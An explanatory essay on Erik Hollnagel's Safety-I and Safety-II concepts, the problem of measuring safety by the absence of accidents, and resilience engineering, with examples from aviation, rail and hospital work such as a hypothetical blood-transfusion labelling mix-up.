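# Hollnagel on safety as the absence of unacceptable outcomes, and the problem of measuring it

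## What it means to define safety by what does not happen

In ordinary speech and in most technical standards, safety means freedom from harm or the danger of it. A hospital or an airline counts as safe when harmful or dangerous events do not happen there. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who has worked on safety in nuclear power, aviation and health care, calls this view Safety-I. He argues that it leaves the people who manage safety with very little to measure, because an organisation that gets safer has fewer accidents to count. He proposes replacing it with Safety-II, which defines safety as the presence of acceptable outcomes, or results that serve the purpose of the work.

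An accident-free year hardly separates a good airline from a mediocre one, although a reckless airline would probably not have had one. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper that Hollnagel and colleagues wrote for EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, cites industry figures showing that the world's airlines made 37.5 million flights in 2012 and had 75 accidents, fifteen of them fatal. At that rate of one accident per 500,000 flights, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would have an accident about once in five years. If accidents fall at random, it would have no accidents in roughly four years out of five, and an airline twice as dangerous would still have an accident-free year about two times in three. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, describe industries whose safety record, measured by the absence of negative events,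 has stopped improving, and which are then sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents.

### The definitions in use

Official definitions of safety mostly require low risk, rather than an absence of accidents. The EUROCONTROL paper quotes one such definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) adopts the wording of ISO 12100, the machinery standard, for robots. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions that carmakers use, from ISO 26262 for road vehicles in general and UL 4600 for autonomous ones.

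| Definition | Field | What safety requires | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Civil aviation | Possible harm "reduced to, and maintained at or below, an acceptable level" | Harm to people, damage to property |
| ISO 12100 | Machinery | "Freedom from unacceptable risk" | Injury or damage |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | "Absence of unreasonable risk" | Physical injury or damage to people |
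| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles | Acceptable risk after mitigation, as the developer's safety case sets it out | Harm to people, animals, property or the environment |

The wording used for machinery dates back to at least 1986. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" and takes the phrase from a guide published that year. ICAO's definition also requires that the acceptable level of risk be achieved through continuous hazard identification and risk management, so an airline that avoided accidents only by luck would not meet it. ISO 26262 is narrower than the others because it covers only harm caused by malfunctions. Koopman and Widen think that is too narrow for driverless cars.

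### Harm, risk and outcome

These definitions depend on a few terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. Suppose a cleaner leaves a hospital corridor wet. The wet floor is a hazard, a potential source of harm. When a patient walks onto it, the patient is exposed to the hazard, which ISO 12100 calls a hazardous situation. If the patient falls and breaks a hip, the broken hip is the harm.

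ISO 26262 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-100 chance of losing three days' work and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing thirty then both come to an expected loss of 0.03 days. Yet someone who could not manage a month off work may accept the first risk but not the second.

An outcome is what happened on a particular occasion. The patient who crosses the wet floor and reaches the day room has had an acceptable outcome, but ran the same risk as the patient who fell. A year without accidents is therefore not necessarily a low-risk year. Nobody can see a risk directly, so organisations tend to judge safety by outcomes. According to EUROCONTROL, managers set safety goals as a reduction in the number of adverse outcomes over a given period, and consider the system safe if nothing happens for long enough.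 Hollnagel calls both ideas, few accidents and acceptable risk, Safety-I. This reasonably describes how many organisations judge themselves, but it fits the standards less well, because their wording would allow a regulator to call an operation unsafe before anyone had been harmed.

Probability and severity are estimates about the world, but calling their combination "acceptable" is a decision about what people will put up with, which depends on who runs the risk. A chart that Billarand (2021) presented to a workshop on radiation protection marks one band of yearly probabilities of death as tolerable for workers but unacceptable for the public except in exceptional circumstances. The physical danger is the same for both groups, but workers have, at least in principle, agreed to the job and are paid for it.

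Standards writers mostly leave the threshold open. ISO 26262 ties "unreasonable" to what is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts", rather than to a numerical limit. The IEC, the international body for electrical standards, notes in its definition for electrical energy storage that the intolerable level "should be defined case by case". The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, adds that standards aim for the best balance of several factors, including human behaviour. UL 4600 requires the developer who writes the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe, to also define what "safe" means in it. Koopman and Widen remark on the latitude this gives.

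Hollnagel's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes involves the same judgement. A scar is acceptable after an operation the patient needed, but not after a fall in the corridor. Neither side in the argument about Safety-II defines safety in purely physical terms.

### Reason's remark and two kinds of indicator

James Reason, a British psychologist known for the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, pointed out before Hollnagel that safety has a negative definition. In a 2000 article, *Safety paradoxes and safety culture*, he wrote that safety is "defined and measured more by its absence than its presence". Hollnagel includes the remark in *Health Care* (2017), a set of lecture slides, and in *Safer Systems* (2021).

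Reason (2008) compares safety with health in *In Search of Safety*, the last chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. People know a lot about the moments when either one fails and rather little about the long periods when it doesn't. He found dictionary definitions unhelpful. One was "freedom from danger or risks", which no airline or nuclear plant has ever had, since gravity and radioactive material do not go away. He preferred to think of safety as a system's intrinsic resistance to its hazards, which he illustrated with an egg and a glass bowl on a tray. The egg is vulnerable when it sits on top of the upturned bowl and resistant when it sits inside the bowl, but it survives in either position if nobody tilts the tray.

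Because accidents depend partly on chance, a vulnerable organisation can escape disaster for years and a resistant one can still have a terrible accident. Reason thought that more resistant organisations had better accident records over the long run, but that the link was weak within any one accounting period. Where accident rates have fallen very low, as in aviation and nuclear power, he held that very little can be learned from the record about how resistant a given organisation is.

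Reason wanted two sorts of measurement. Lagging indicators, which he called reactive outcome measures, count what has already gone wrong. Hollnagel's slides list some that American hospitals use, such as respiratory failure after surgery, or an accidental puncture or laceration. Reason also counted near misses as lagging indicators because, although nobody was hurt, the event has happened and staff can report it. Leading indicators, or proactive process measures, are meant to show the state of safety before harm occurs. Managers get them from regular checks on areas such as maintenance, training, scheduling and procedures. Reason warned that no single figure sums up an organisation's "safety health", and that managers have to sample, much as a doctor takes a few vital signs. Each leading indicator needs its own evidence that it is associated with fewer injuries later.

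### Weick's dynamic non-event

Hollnagel also builds on the American organisational theorist Karl Weick's description of reliability as a "dynamic non-event". Weick used the phrase in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), which drew on air traffic control and NASA. In the mid-1980s, a group at Berkeley had begun to study organisations that run hazardous operations with very few failures. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them.

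In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, another chapter of the same book, Reason explains why reliability is called a "dynamic non-event". It is dynamic because people keep a process within its limits by adjusting and compensating from moment to moment. It is a non-event because a safe outcome attracts hardly any attention. Reason compares the work to keeping a knot in the middle of a rubber band inside a marked zone while another force pulls at one end. The knot stays put only if the operator pulls the other end equally hard at the same time, and someone watching only the knot would conclude that nothing was happening.

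An operation on a newborn baby's heart, which Reason takes from the researcher Jane Carthey's observations, shows what can happen during such a non-event. The surgeon forgot to take a swab out of the cavity around the heart. The scrub nurse said several times that her count was one short, but the surgeon carried on. After ten minutes she said she would hand over no more instruments. The surgeon then had to look and found the swab, which had been pressing on a coronary artery while the heart-lung machine hid the effect. This averted a crisis after the bypass. The operation adds nothing to a count of harmed patients, and neither does one in which no one mislaid a swab.

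Weick used the phrase "dynamic non-event" to describe reliability, which usually means that a system consistently does what its users expect. Reason and Hollnagel both apply the phrase to safety, and Hollnagel writes in his slides that "Safety is a dynamic non-event". Reliability and safety overlap a good deal in an operating theatre, where doing the job properly is nearly the same as not hurting the patient. They can differ elsewhere, since a machine can repeat a dangerous movement with perfect reliability.

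### Hollnagel and resilience engineering

Hollnagel has a doctorate in psychology and, according to the author's note in his *Safety-II in Practice*, has worked in universities, research centres and industry since 1971. In the early 1980s he and David Woods founded cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and their machines as one working unit. He came to medicine by accident. He recalls in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019) that he was a professor of computer science in Sweden when people at the university hospital asked for help with their risk and safety training. He later held chairs in France and Denmark.

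Safety-II grew out of resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep functioning under expected and unexpected conditions. Fourteen researchers held its first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004, and in 2006 Hollnagel, Woods and the software safety engineer Nancy Leveson published its founding book. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, counts it among the latest contributions to safety research to have become a school of their own. According to EUROCONTROL, it arose because safety thinking had reached an impasse. Over the second half of the twentieth century, investigators had shifted their focus from broken components to human factors, and then to organisations and their culture. But many still explained accidents with models like Herbert Heinrich's row of falling dominoes, from 1931, in which each event triggers the next. Resilience engineers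 start from a different premise, for which Hollnagel likes to quote Woods, that "failures are the flip side of successes". They mean that people do much the same things on the day of an accident as on other days.

The premise makes most sense for a sociotechnical system, in which people, machines and an organisation work together and the result depends on all of them. Hollnagel gives a Danish example in the PSNet interview. Health care managers bought an expensive record system on the understanding that doctors would dictate their own notes, and they dismissed nearly all the secretaries. The system did not work as promised, and about two years later they had to hire many of the secretaries back. Testing the software alone could not have shown them how the hospital would run without those secretaries. In discussing safety, EUROCONTROL similarly argues that a component such as a pump either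 works or has failed, but that it is "meaningless" to sort people and organisations that way, because they are always adjusting to conditions.

### Which view belongs to whom

Hollnagel describes the view that safety is the absence of unacceptable outcomes in order to criticise it, though readers who know him only from quotation sometimes credit him with it. In lecture slides, Hollnagel (2010) attributes the habit of measuring safety by the absence of negative outcomes to "the common understanding". In *Is safety a subject for science?*, Hollnagel (2014) says more bluntly that safety is conventionally defined by what happens when it is absent, and that a definition that made sense would rest on what happens when it is present. By 2021 he was presenting both definitions together, as a condition of being without unacceptable outcomes (Safety-I) and a condition of being with acceptable ones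 (Safety-II).

Hollnagel gave the label Safety-I to other people's practice, and those people may dispute his description of it. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) says the description has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least seventy years.

An invented conversation in *Safer Systems* shows what Hollnagel thinks the convention leaves out. An industrialist wants fewer accidents, or none, and an academic tells him that the easy solution is to have his people do nothing. The industrialist protests that he also wants production to continue. The academic replies that, in that case, his problem was never only how to avoid accidents, but also how to make sure that work goes well. Hollnagel still thinks accidents matter. The EUROCONTROL paper deems a system unsafe if adverse outcomes occur, keeps most of the existing methods, and recommends that safety managers combine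 the two ways of thinking.

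## Hollnagel's argument that an absence cannot be measured directly

Hollnagel's objection to Safety-I is largely a practical one, about what safety managers can show for their work. The white paper for EUROCONTROL gives the reasoning most fully, and it comes down to five steps:

1. Safety-I defines safety by its opposite, that is, by what happens when safety is absent.
2. People therefore judge the level of safety from the number of adverse outcomes, and the level goes up as the number goes down.
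3. Perfect safety would mean no adverse outcomes, and so nothing to measure.
4. An organisation in that position cannot demonstrate that its efforts to improve safety have worked.
5. Its safety managers will then find it very difficult to argue for continued resources.

In his 2017 keynote slides on health care, Hollnagel asks why anyone who wants something to increase would use a proxy measure that decreases. SESAR, the programme to modernise Europe's air traffic management, aimed to improve safety tenfold, and in the white paper Hollnagel and his colleagues wonder how anyone could measure such an increase by counting how many fewer things go wrong. Some doctors have taken up the argument. In *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) call it a paradox that hospitals assess patient safety by the frequency of adverse events, and so by the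 absence of safety.

The SESAR puzzle has a fairly simple answer, at least for aviation as a whole. In 2012 the world's airlines had one accident per 500,000 flights. A tenfold improvement would make it one per five million, or between seven and eight accidents a year with the same traffic, and a change of that size would be hard for analysts to miss. A measure can also work well even if it falls as things improve, as running times and golf scores do. Measuring improvement becomes a problem when accidents are close to zero, and aviation worldwide is not there yet. Hollnagel and his colleagues themselves open the white paper by citing 2012 as the safest year on record, based on its very low accident rate, and they call this an achievement.

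Hollnagel's definition of Safety-I covers unacceptable risk as well as adverse outcomes, but the rest of his argument deals only with outcomes. Yet engineers can assess a risk before anything has gone wrong, for instance by working out how much damage a system can take. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) treats safety as a matter of sorting a system's states into safe and unsafe ones, and gives network survivability analysis as a method that fits this view. The analyst finds out how many failures a network can suffer before it stops functioning. A higher number is better, and the analysis works even if the network has never failed. The same paper supports Hollnagel's claim of a gap, reporting that researchers have given safety much less quantitative treatment than risk or reliability.

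### Accidents and non-accidents

Hollnagel's keynote slides turn two ways of thinking about safety into formulas. One makes safety a sum over accidents:

Safety = Σ Accidentᵢ, for i = 1 to n

Here n is the number of accidents, and if each counts as one, the sum is n. Read literally, the formula makes the organisation with the most accidents the safest. It works better as a description of what managers add up before they interpret a lower total as greater safety. Hollnagel grants that it is easy to count how much goes wrong, but doubts that the count measures safety. In the slides for a companion talk, Hollnagel (2017) says that the count measures the lack of safety.

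The other formula starts from Weick's dynamic non-event and makes safety a sum over non-accidents:

Safety = Σ ØAccidentᵢ, for i = 1 to n

The symbol Ø marks an accident that did not happen. The number of these non-events at least goes up as safety improves, but Hollnagel thinks that nobody could count them, because a non-event "can neither be observed, nor measured". Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, quote a fuller explanation from his 2014 book on Safety-I and Safety-II. There he calls Weick's definition very clever, but argues that a non-event has by definition not happened, and he does not see how to count one or even notice it.

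An accident has a time, a place and usually a report, but a non-accident has none of these, so it is not obvious how many non-accidents there are. The n in the formula has no value until someone picks a unit. For example, one uneventful landing at Frankfurt could count as a single non-accident, as one for each nearby aircraft that the plane did not hit, or as one for each minute in which the engines kept running.

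Non-accidents are easy to count once someone chooses a unit. If the unit is a flight, and each of the 75 accidents in 2012 involved one flight, then 37,499,925 of that year's 37.5 million flights were non-accidents. Subtraction gives this figure without anyone having to observe the flights. Hollnagel's claim that non-events cannot be measured is therefore too strong, although the choice of unit is arbitrary and the total gives no information beyond the two numbers used to calculate it.

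Whether people can observe a non-event depends on what they expected. *Safety-I and Safety-II* (Hollnagel, 2013), an earlier set of slides, cites Sherlock Holmes's remark about the dog that did nothing in the night-time. Holmes noticed the silence because he knew that the dog would have barked at a stranger. Hollnagel takes the story to mean that people must know what usually happens before they can notice what is unusual. This is sensible, but the story also shows a well-prepared observer noticing that something did not happen.

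### The dispute over non-events

Hollnagel responds by redefining safety as a dynamic event. The event is now an activity that goes well, such as a plane landing on time, and a failure is the non-event. His third formula therefore adds up acceptable outcomes. Weick and his co-author Kathleen Sutcliffe saw no need for the change. They wrote in 2013 that their advice to organisations to be preoccupied with failure was compatible with Safety-II as long as people think of safety as a dynamic non-event.

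Haavik and colleagues use this small disagreement to compare resilience engineering with research on high reliability organisations, which grew out of the Berkeley group's work. They conclude at first that Hollnagel is doing little more than playing with words. They point out that in Weick's phrase, "dynamic" refers to the work and "non-event" to its result. Swapping the names of successes and failures does not by itself make either easier to count.

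Haavik and colleagues also read Hollnagel more generously, as wanting researchers to look at something different. High reliability researchers start from organisations that perform extraordinarily well and ask what others could learn from them. Resilience engineers prefer to study normal operations, where the outcome is not given in advance. Calling safety an event draws attention to the work that produces it. Haavik and colleagues also ask who cannot see this work. Managers and designers may know little about it, but the people who do it know very well what they are doing. Researchers who study workplaces, including London Underground control rooms, have been describing such adjustments, which they simply call work, since at least the early 1990s.

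The heart operation with the mislaid swab ended in a non-event, but Jane Carthey's observations show what the scrub nurse did, and roughly when, to get the surgeon to look.

When Haavik returned to the dispute in 2021, he doubted that the two sides could settle it, because Weick is talking about accidents that do not happen and Hollnagel about desired outcomes that do. Haavik thinks that what is visible depends on the method used, not on the nature of the thing studied. He recommends sociologists' studies of "articulation work", the often unacknowledged work people do to cope with the unexpected. He also warns against underestimating the effort of counting what goes right, since researchers would need better methods of describing work as well as money for counting. This is a smaller problem than the one Hollnagel began with, because non-events can be observed if a trained observer can see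 people keeping a system safe.

### The missing denominator

Both of Hollnagel's formulas give totals, and totals grow with activity. An airline that doubles its flights will probably have more accidents without becoming more dangerous. To allow for this, analysts divide the number of accidents by the exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. Hollnagel argues that organisations usually cannot do this properly, because they know the number of accidents or incidents, with some uncertainty, but usually do not know the denominator, which his 2017 keynote describes as the number of cases in which something went well.

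His own slides contain several denominators. The 2013 set calls the figure "mostly unknown" and then supplies it for an airport and a national railway:

| Activity | Occasions | What went wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft movements, Frankfurt, 2011 | 490,007 | 10 infringements of the required separation | 2.04 in 100,000 |
| Aircraft movements, Frankfurt, 2011 | 490,007 | 11 runway incursions | 2.25 in 100,000 |
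| Trains stopping at red signals, Belgium, 2012 | about 13 million | 130 trains passed the signal | 1 in 100,000 |
| Trains stopping at red signals, Belgium, 2012 | about 13 million | 1 accident | 7.7 in 100 million |

The 2017 keynote adds a medical example, in which about one blood sample in 2,000 goes into a tube with the wrong patient's label. Estimating that rate requires some idea of how many samples staff take. In his 2021 article, Hollnagel writes that workplaces typically measure safety by the rate of near misses, injuries, illnesses and deaths, and a rate already includes a denominator.

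Near misses are hard to turn into rates when nobody logs how often the activity takes place. A hospital knows how many patients it admitted, but probably not how often someone interrupted a nurse who was measuring out a drug, or how often a porter crossed a wet floor.

Hollnagel also describes the denominator in two ways. In the 2013 slides it is the number of cases in which something could have happened but did not, while in the keynote it is the number in which something went well. Of the 130 Belgian trains that passed a red signal, nearly all avoided an accident, but no railway manager would say that those journeys had gone well. Neither number is the right denominator, because a rate should be divided by all the occasions, including the failures. The error hardly matters for trains but matters more in hospitals, where the 2013 slides give the likelihood that medical care will harm a patient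 as one in ten admissions. Dividing one harmed patient by the nine unharmed ones would give 11 per cent instead of 10.

Hollnagel's argument is stronger as a claim about what we understand than as a claim about what we can count. His keynote slide on mislabelled blood samples draws on an Australian report with forty recommendations for reducing the errors, twelve of them about equipment and nine about staff. All forty concern the one sample in 2,000 that is mislabelled. A laboratory can easily count the other 1,999, but it would not learn from the count how staff got them right. According to the white paper, regulators demand detailed reports on accidents and incidents, but no authority requires anyone to look at what works well.

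### Separating the difficulties

Hollnagel conflates three difficulties that have different remedies. The mildest is the lack of a natural unit. Someone has to decide whether to count flights, landings or hours, and others may choose differently, but the same is true of many respectable statistics.

The rarity of serious harm is a harder problem. Belgium had one accident in about 13 million stops at a red signal. If it had zero or two the next year, the railway would learn very little about whether its trains had become safer. This difficulty comes from rarity rather than absence, because a treatment that cured one patient in 13 million would be just as hard to evaluate. The problem does not arise where harm is common. If one patient in ten were harmed, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would have about 2,000 harmed patients, more than enough to detect a large improvement.

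Even a very small count can be informative if it is higher than expected. Hollnagel's 2013 slides mention the Boeing 787, which had battery problems soon after it entered service. Boeing had estimated the probability of a battery failure at one in ten million, but two batteries failed in the first 52,000 flight hours. If the estimate was per flight hour, the observed rate was nearly 400 times higher, and two failures were enough to cast serious doubt on the estimate. If no battery had failed in those hours, the record would have been consistent with both Boeing's estimate and a failure rate many times higher.

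A clean record does not reveal its cause, and better counting does not change that. In *In Search of Safety*, Reason discusses studies of how many accidents different people had when exposed to comparable hazards over the same period. More than half of those assessed had none. He thought that some had probably been lucky and others had characteristics that protected them, but he could not tell which were which from the zeros. A larger sample reduces the role of luck but leaves the explanation open. A million uneventful flights are good evidence that flying is safe, but they do not show how much the pilots, the mechanics or the aircraft contributed, even if an airline records them as a million successes.

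### How people measure other absences

Other fields measure absences with confidence. Physicists measure a vacuum, which is an absence of gas, by the pressure of the gas that remains. At a ten-millionth of a pascal, about a trillionth of atmospheric pressure, a cubic centimetre at room temperature still contains some 25 million molecules. The measure decreases as the vacuum improves, as accident counts do when safety improves under Safety-I, but physicists don't consider this a problem. The measure works because there is always plenty of gas left to detect, and because pressure is the property physicists want to know about. An accident count, however, is an indirect sign of an airline's condition and partly a matter of chance.

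Sterility is closer to safety, because the outcome to be avoided is rare. Manufacturers of surgical instruments commonly aim for no more than one chance in a million that a living microbe remains on an item. They could never confirm this by testing finished instruments, so they put a known number of very hardy spores into the steriliser and measure how fast they die. If steam kills nine-tenths of the survivors every minute and a half, a million spores will be down to about one after nine minutes, and after nine more the expected number is one in a million. The manufacturer measures the death rate while there are still enough spores to count, then extrapolates. Airlines have no equally dependable law for predicting crashes from small incidents, and they cannot expose passengers to extra danger to find one.

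How much a report of no disease means depends on how hard people have looked. Before the World Health Organization certifies a region as free of wild polio, it requires years without cases and proof that doctors would have noticed one. Other conditions also cause sudden limp paralysis in children, so each year a country is expected to find at least one non-polio case per 100,000 children under fifteen. Finding those cases but no polio is meaningful evidence that polio is absent, whereas a country that reports no paralysis of any kind probably has poor surveillance. Safety managers can apply the same reasoning to a ward or depot that reports no incidents by asking how many minor ones its staff would normally have reported.

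Hollnagel uses health for a different purpose, to support his view that safety should mean more than a lack of accidents. His companion slides quote the World Health Organization's definition of health, which requires complete physical, mental and social well-being, not just freedom from illness. But the example counts against his argument about measurement, since a laboratory can test for tuberculosis much more easily than anyone can measure complete well-being.

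The pressure in a chamber and the microbes on a scalpel are also facts about the present. People who call an airline safe partly mean that it would cope with a storm or an engine failure that has not happened yet. Reason's egg models this better than any accident count. Someone can check whether the egg is inside the bowl or balanced on top of it without waiting for the tray to tilt, although in a real organisation knowing where to look is much harder.

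### Showing success to the people who pay

Hollnagel's claim that success becomes impossible to demonstrate is fair for an organisation that has always had a clean record, because a run of years without accidents is poor evidence for a safety programme on its own. The claim is too sweeping for an organisation whose record has only recently become clean. A railway that used to have ten accidents a year and now has none can compare the two periods, and its case is stronger if similar railways without the programme have not improved. However, it cannot show further improvement by the same measure, or tell whether last year's spending was still necessary.

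The evidence for the claim about resources is mixed. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) reports a survey of 97 people on the role of accidents and failures in safety work. They clearly disagreed that a lack of failures reduces the need for safety activities, and they thought known accidents were important in arguing for safety. Their answers varied more on whether a lack of accidents weakens the argument. The respondents work on safety, so the survey does not show how finance directors see the matter. Reason was less hopeful about senior managers. He thought that a loss or a frightening near miss prompts them to spend on safety, but that they then "forget to be afraid" and move the money back to production.

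Hollnagel's alternative has a similar difficulty. According to the white paper, organisations that count what goes right can demonstrate that their efforts have worked, and will find it easier to argue for resources. But in the PSNet interview, Robert Wachter asked him how a hospital short of resources could justify giving staff time to talk about their everyday work. Hollnagel, who had just completed a pilot study of such conversations in Sweden, replied that there was a return, but that nobody could measure it in the next two weeks or two months. He was confident that it would come in the longer term, but the manager of a conventional safety programme could give the same answer.

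### Whether a science can rest on missing safety

Hollnagel also applies the argument to safety research. In another set of slides, Hollnagel (2015) asks how anyone can improve safety by studying accidents, which by definition lack it. In *Is safety a subject for science?*, he asks whether safety is a proper subject for scientific investigation, leaving aside whether safety science is a proper science. He concludes that researchers should focus on situations where nothing goes wrong.

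Scientists have often learned what something does by studying cases where it is missing. In 1889 Joseph von Mering and Oskar Minkowski removed a dog's pancreas, and the dog developed diabetes, which gave them the first good evidence that the pancreas controls blood sugar. Some safety is also present in accidents and incidents. Reason points out that incident reports can show which safeguards held and prevented something worse. If a train passes a red signal and an automatic brake stops it, investigators can study a failure and a success in the same event.

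Von Mering and Minkowski could interpret their result because they knew what healthy dogs were like, but accident investigators often lack that comparison. Hollnagel's 2013 slides describe air traffic control at Frankfurt, where using a shorter, friendlier version of a standard radio message saves about 1.7 seconds. At peak times controllers handle more than 50 arrivals an hour, with about 14 transmissions for each, so saving even one second per transmission frees some 11 minutes an hour. If two aircraft came too close and the recording showed that the controller had used the short version, the wording would look like a cause. But it would explain very little if controllers used the short version just as often when nothing went wrong, and only recordings from uneventful days could show whether they did.

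This is a good reason to study ordinary work, but also to keep studying accidents, since a comparison needs both. *What is safety science?*, a summary of a paper on the nature of the discipline, treats safety as the absence of accidents and calls for broader perspectives on uncertainty. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, are closer to Hollnagel and want researchers to make work, rather than accidents, their main object of study. Their reason is that they think the field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and their case does not depend on a particular definition of safety.

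## Safety-II and safety as the presence of acceptable outcomes

Hollnagel's way around the difficulty of measuring an absence is to define safety by results that do occur. The EUROCONTROL white paper defines Safety-II as a condition in which "the number of successful outcomes is as high as possible", and adds that it is the ability to succeed under varying conditions. In his 2017 keynote slides, Hollnagel gives the definition as a formula:

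Safety = Σ (acceptable outcome)ᵢ, for i = 1 to n

Here n is the number of acceptable outcomes, such as flights that land as planned or patients who get the treatment they came for. People can observe a landing, so the formula avoids the problem Hollnagel finds with non-accidents. Like his other two formulas, it gives a total, so on a literal reading a busy hospital is safer than a quiet one. Elsewhere in the slides he calls a system safe "if as much as possible goes right", which sounds more like a proportion.

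The definition combines the number of successful outcomes, which describes what has already happened, with the ability to succeed under varying conditions, which also covers situations the organisation has not yet faced. A ferry company that has sailed only in calm weather may have thousands of successful crossings behind it and very little ability to cope with a storm. Hollnagel wants both because the outcomes give safety managers something to observe and the ability gives them a reason to expect further successes.

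### Why people adjust their work

The definition rests on a theory of how work succeeds, which starts from the claim that nobody can fully specify complex work in advance. Hollnagel calls a system tractable if people can understand how it functions, and intractable if they cannot. A description of an intractable system would need many details, and the system would probably change before the description was finished. Instructions for working in such a system are therefore always incomplete.

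Adding more rules does not solve this. Hollnagel's slides cite a 2011 article by Jane Carthey and colleagues, who found that emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies. In 2015 Hollnagel wrote a health care version of the EUROCONTROL paper with Robert Wears, an American emergency physician, and Jeffrey Braithwaite, an Australian health researcher. They mention publicly funded health systems with more than 2,000 policies in force, and guidelines on common complaints such as asthma that run to fifty pages or more. A doctor who read and applied every page for every patient would have almost no time left for treatment.

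People get work done by adjusting it to the conditions they find, which Hollnagel calls performance variability. He compares it to walking through a crowd, where people rarely collide because each keeps adjusting to what the others do or are about to do. Some adjustments create or maintain the conditions that the work needs. Others make up for a lack of time, materials or information, or avoid circumstances that usually cause trouble. Verhagen and colleagues describe emergency department staff who order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results, decide who can wait, and use extra spaces when the department fills up. A protocol could hardly specify when to do each of these, because the right moment depends on how many ambulances arrive and how many beds are free elsewhere in the hospital.

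These adjustments are approximate because the shortages that make them necessary also leave people without the time or information to find the ideal response. Hollnagel describes a constant trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, in which preparing for a task leaves less time to do it. The approximations are usually good enough, but occasionally one is not, or several combine badly, and somebody gets hurt. The same kinds of adjustment therefore produce both success and failure. In *Safer Systems*, Hollnagel credits this idea to the physicist Ernst Mach, who held more than a century ago that knowledge and error have the same mental origins and can be told apart only by their results.

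Hollnagel distinguishes work-as-imagined, which is work as plans and procedures describe it, from work-as-done, which is work as people carry it out. The white paper traces managers' faith in work-as-imagined to Frederick Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). Taylor and his followers broke tasks into small movements, timed them and trained workers in the best method. Their aim was efficiency, but safety managers later took a similar approach, using detailed instructions and training to try to make work-as-done identical to work-as-imagined. Hollnagel thinks this is a mistake because departures from the plan often make the work succeed.

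Hollnagel (2016), in *Resilience Engineering*, recommends that managers strengthen adjustments that seem to be going in the right direction and dampen those that seem to be going in the wrong one. He also recommends making it easier for staff to see what resources they have and what their actions are likely to lead to.

### Parts that work or fail

Hollnagel contrasts this theory with two assumptions that he ascribes to Safety-I. The first is that people can understand a system by taking it apart, whether it is an aircraft, a department or a task. The second, which he calls bimodality, is that each part either works or has failed. The white paper shows the resulting style of explanation in a diagram of a car accident. Its branches lead back to heavy rain, an unmade road, worn tyres and a sleepy driver, each of them a bad condition that an investigator can find and perhaps put right.

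Hollnagel accepts that machines are bimodal, meaning that they either work or fail, but he does not accept this of people. A nurse does the job a little better on some days and a little worse on others, but hardly ever stops functioning altogether.

He also argues that some outcomes emerge from a combination of passing conditions, without any part having failed. The health care edition gives as examples a nurse with a headache, staff celebrating the wedding of a doctor's daughter, and two neighbouring departments in a dispute over resources. All three might be gone by the next morning, so investigators would have to infer them. The white paper says that decomposition and causality cannot explain emergent outcomes. The examples support only the weaker claim that an investigator may find nothing to repair, because a headache that makes a nurse miss a warning is still a cause in the ordinary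 sense, however briefly it lasts.

### A blood transfusion from request to administration

In his slides, Hollnagel uses blood transfusion as an example of a difference between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. He divides it into nine steps: request, sample, sample receipt, testing, component selection, labelling, collection, prescription and administration. He does not explain the difference in the slides, but a hypothetical night on a surgical ward can show how the theory applies.

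A patient is bleeding after an operation and needs red blood cells. In work-as-imagined, a doctor sends the laboratory a complete request. A nurse checks the patient's wristband, takes a sample and labels the tube at the bedside. Someone takes a second sample separately to confirm the blood group. The laboratory tests both samples, selects a matching unit and labels the bag, and a porter collects it. The doctor has meanwhile written the prescription, and the nurse compares the bag with the wristband before starting the transfusion.

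In work-as-done, the doctor phones the laboratory so that the technician can get ready, and fills in the form later. The patient's veins are hard to find, so the nurse draws both samples through one needle and sends the second tube a few minutes after the first. She labels both tubes at the desk, where the light is better. The patient gets the blood sooner and recovers, so the staff have good reason to do the same next time.

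On another night, the porter is about to leave for the laboratory, and the nurse takes samples from two patients on one round. She has four tubes on the desk and puts each patient's labels on the other's tubes. The laboratory's comparison finds nothing wrong, because both tubes with the first patient's name contain the second patient's blood. The technician tests the samples correctly and selects a unit that matches them. The bedside check finds nothing wrong either, because the bag and the wristband carry the same name.

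Even then, the patient may not be harmed. If the two patients' blood groups are random and follow roughly British proportions, about two in three such mix-ups would still provide blood of a compatible ABO group. But if the first patient is group O and the second is group A, the transfusion can kill the first patient.

Investigators who stopped at the swapped labels would probably record a human error. Hollnagel designed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to model how the functions in a piece of work depend on each other and vary. In *FRAM Handbook*, he tells analysts to understand how an activity normally goes well before they try to understand why it failed (Hollnagel, 2018). Analysts on this ward would therefore start by asking where nurses usually label tubes and why. They would learn that labelling at the desk and drawing both samples at once save time on most nights, and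 that the second sample gives no protection when it comes from the same needle as the first. They could not have learned this by counting the patients who received the wrong blood.

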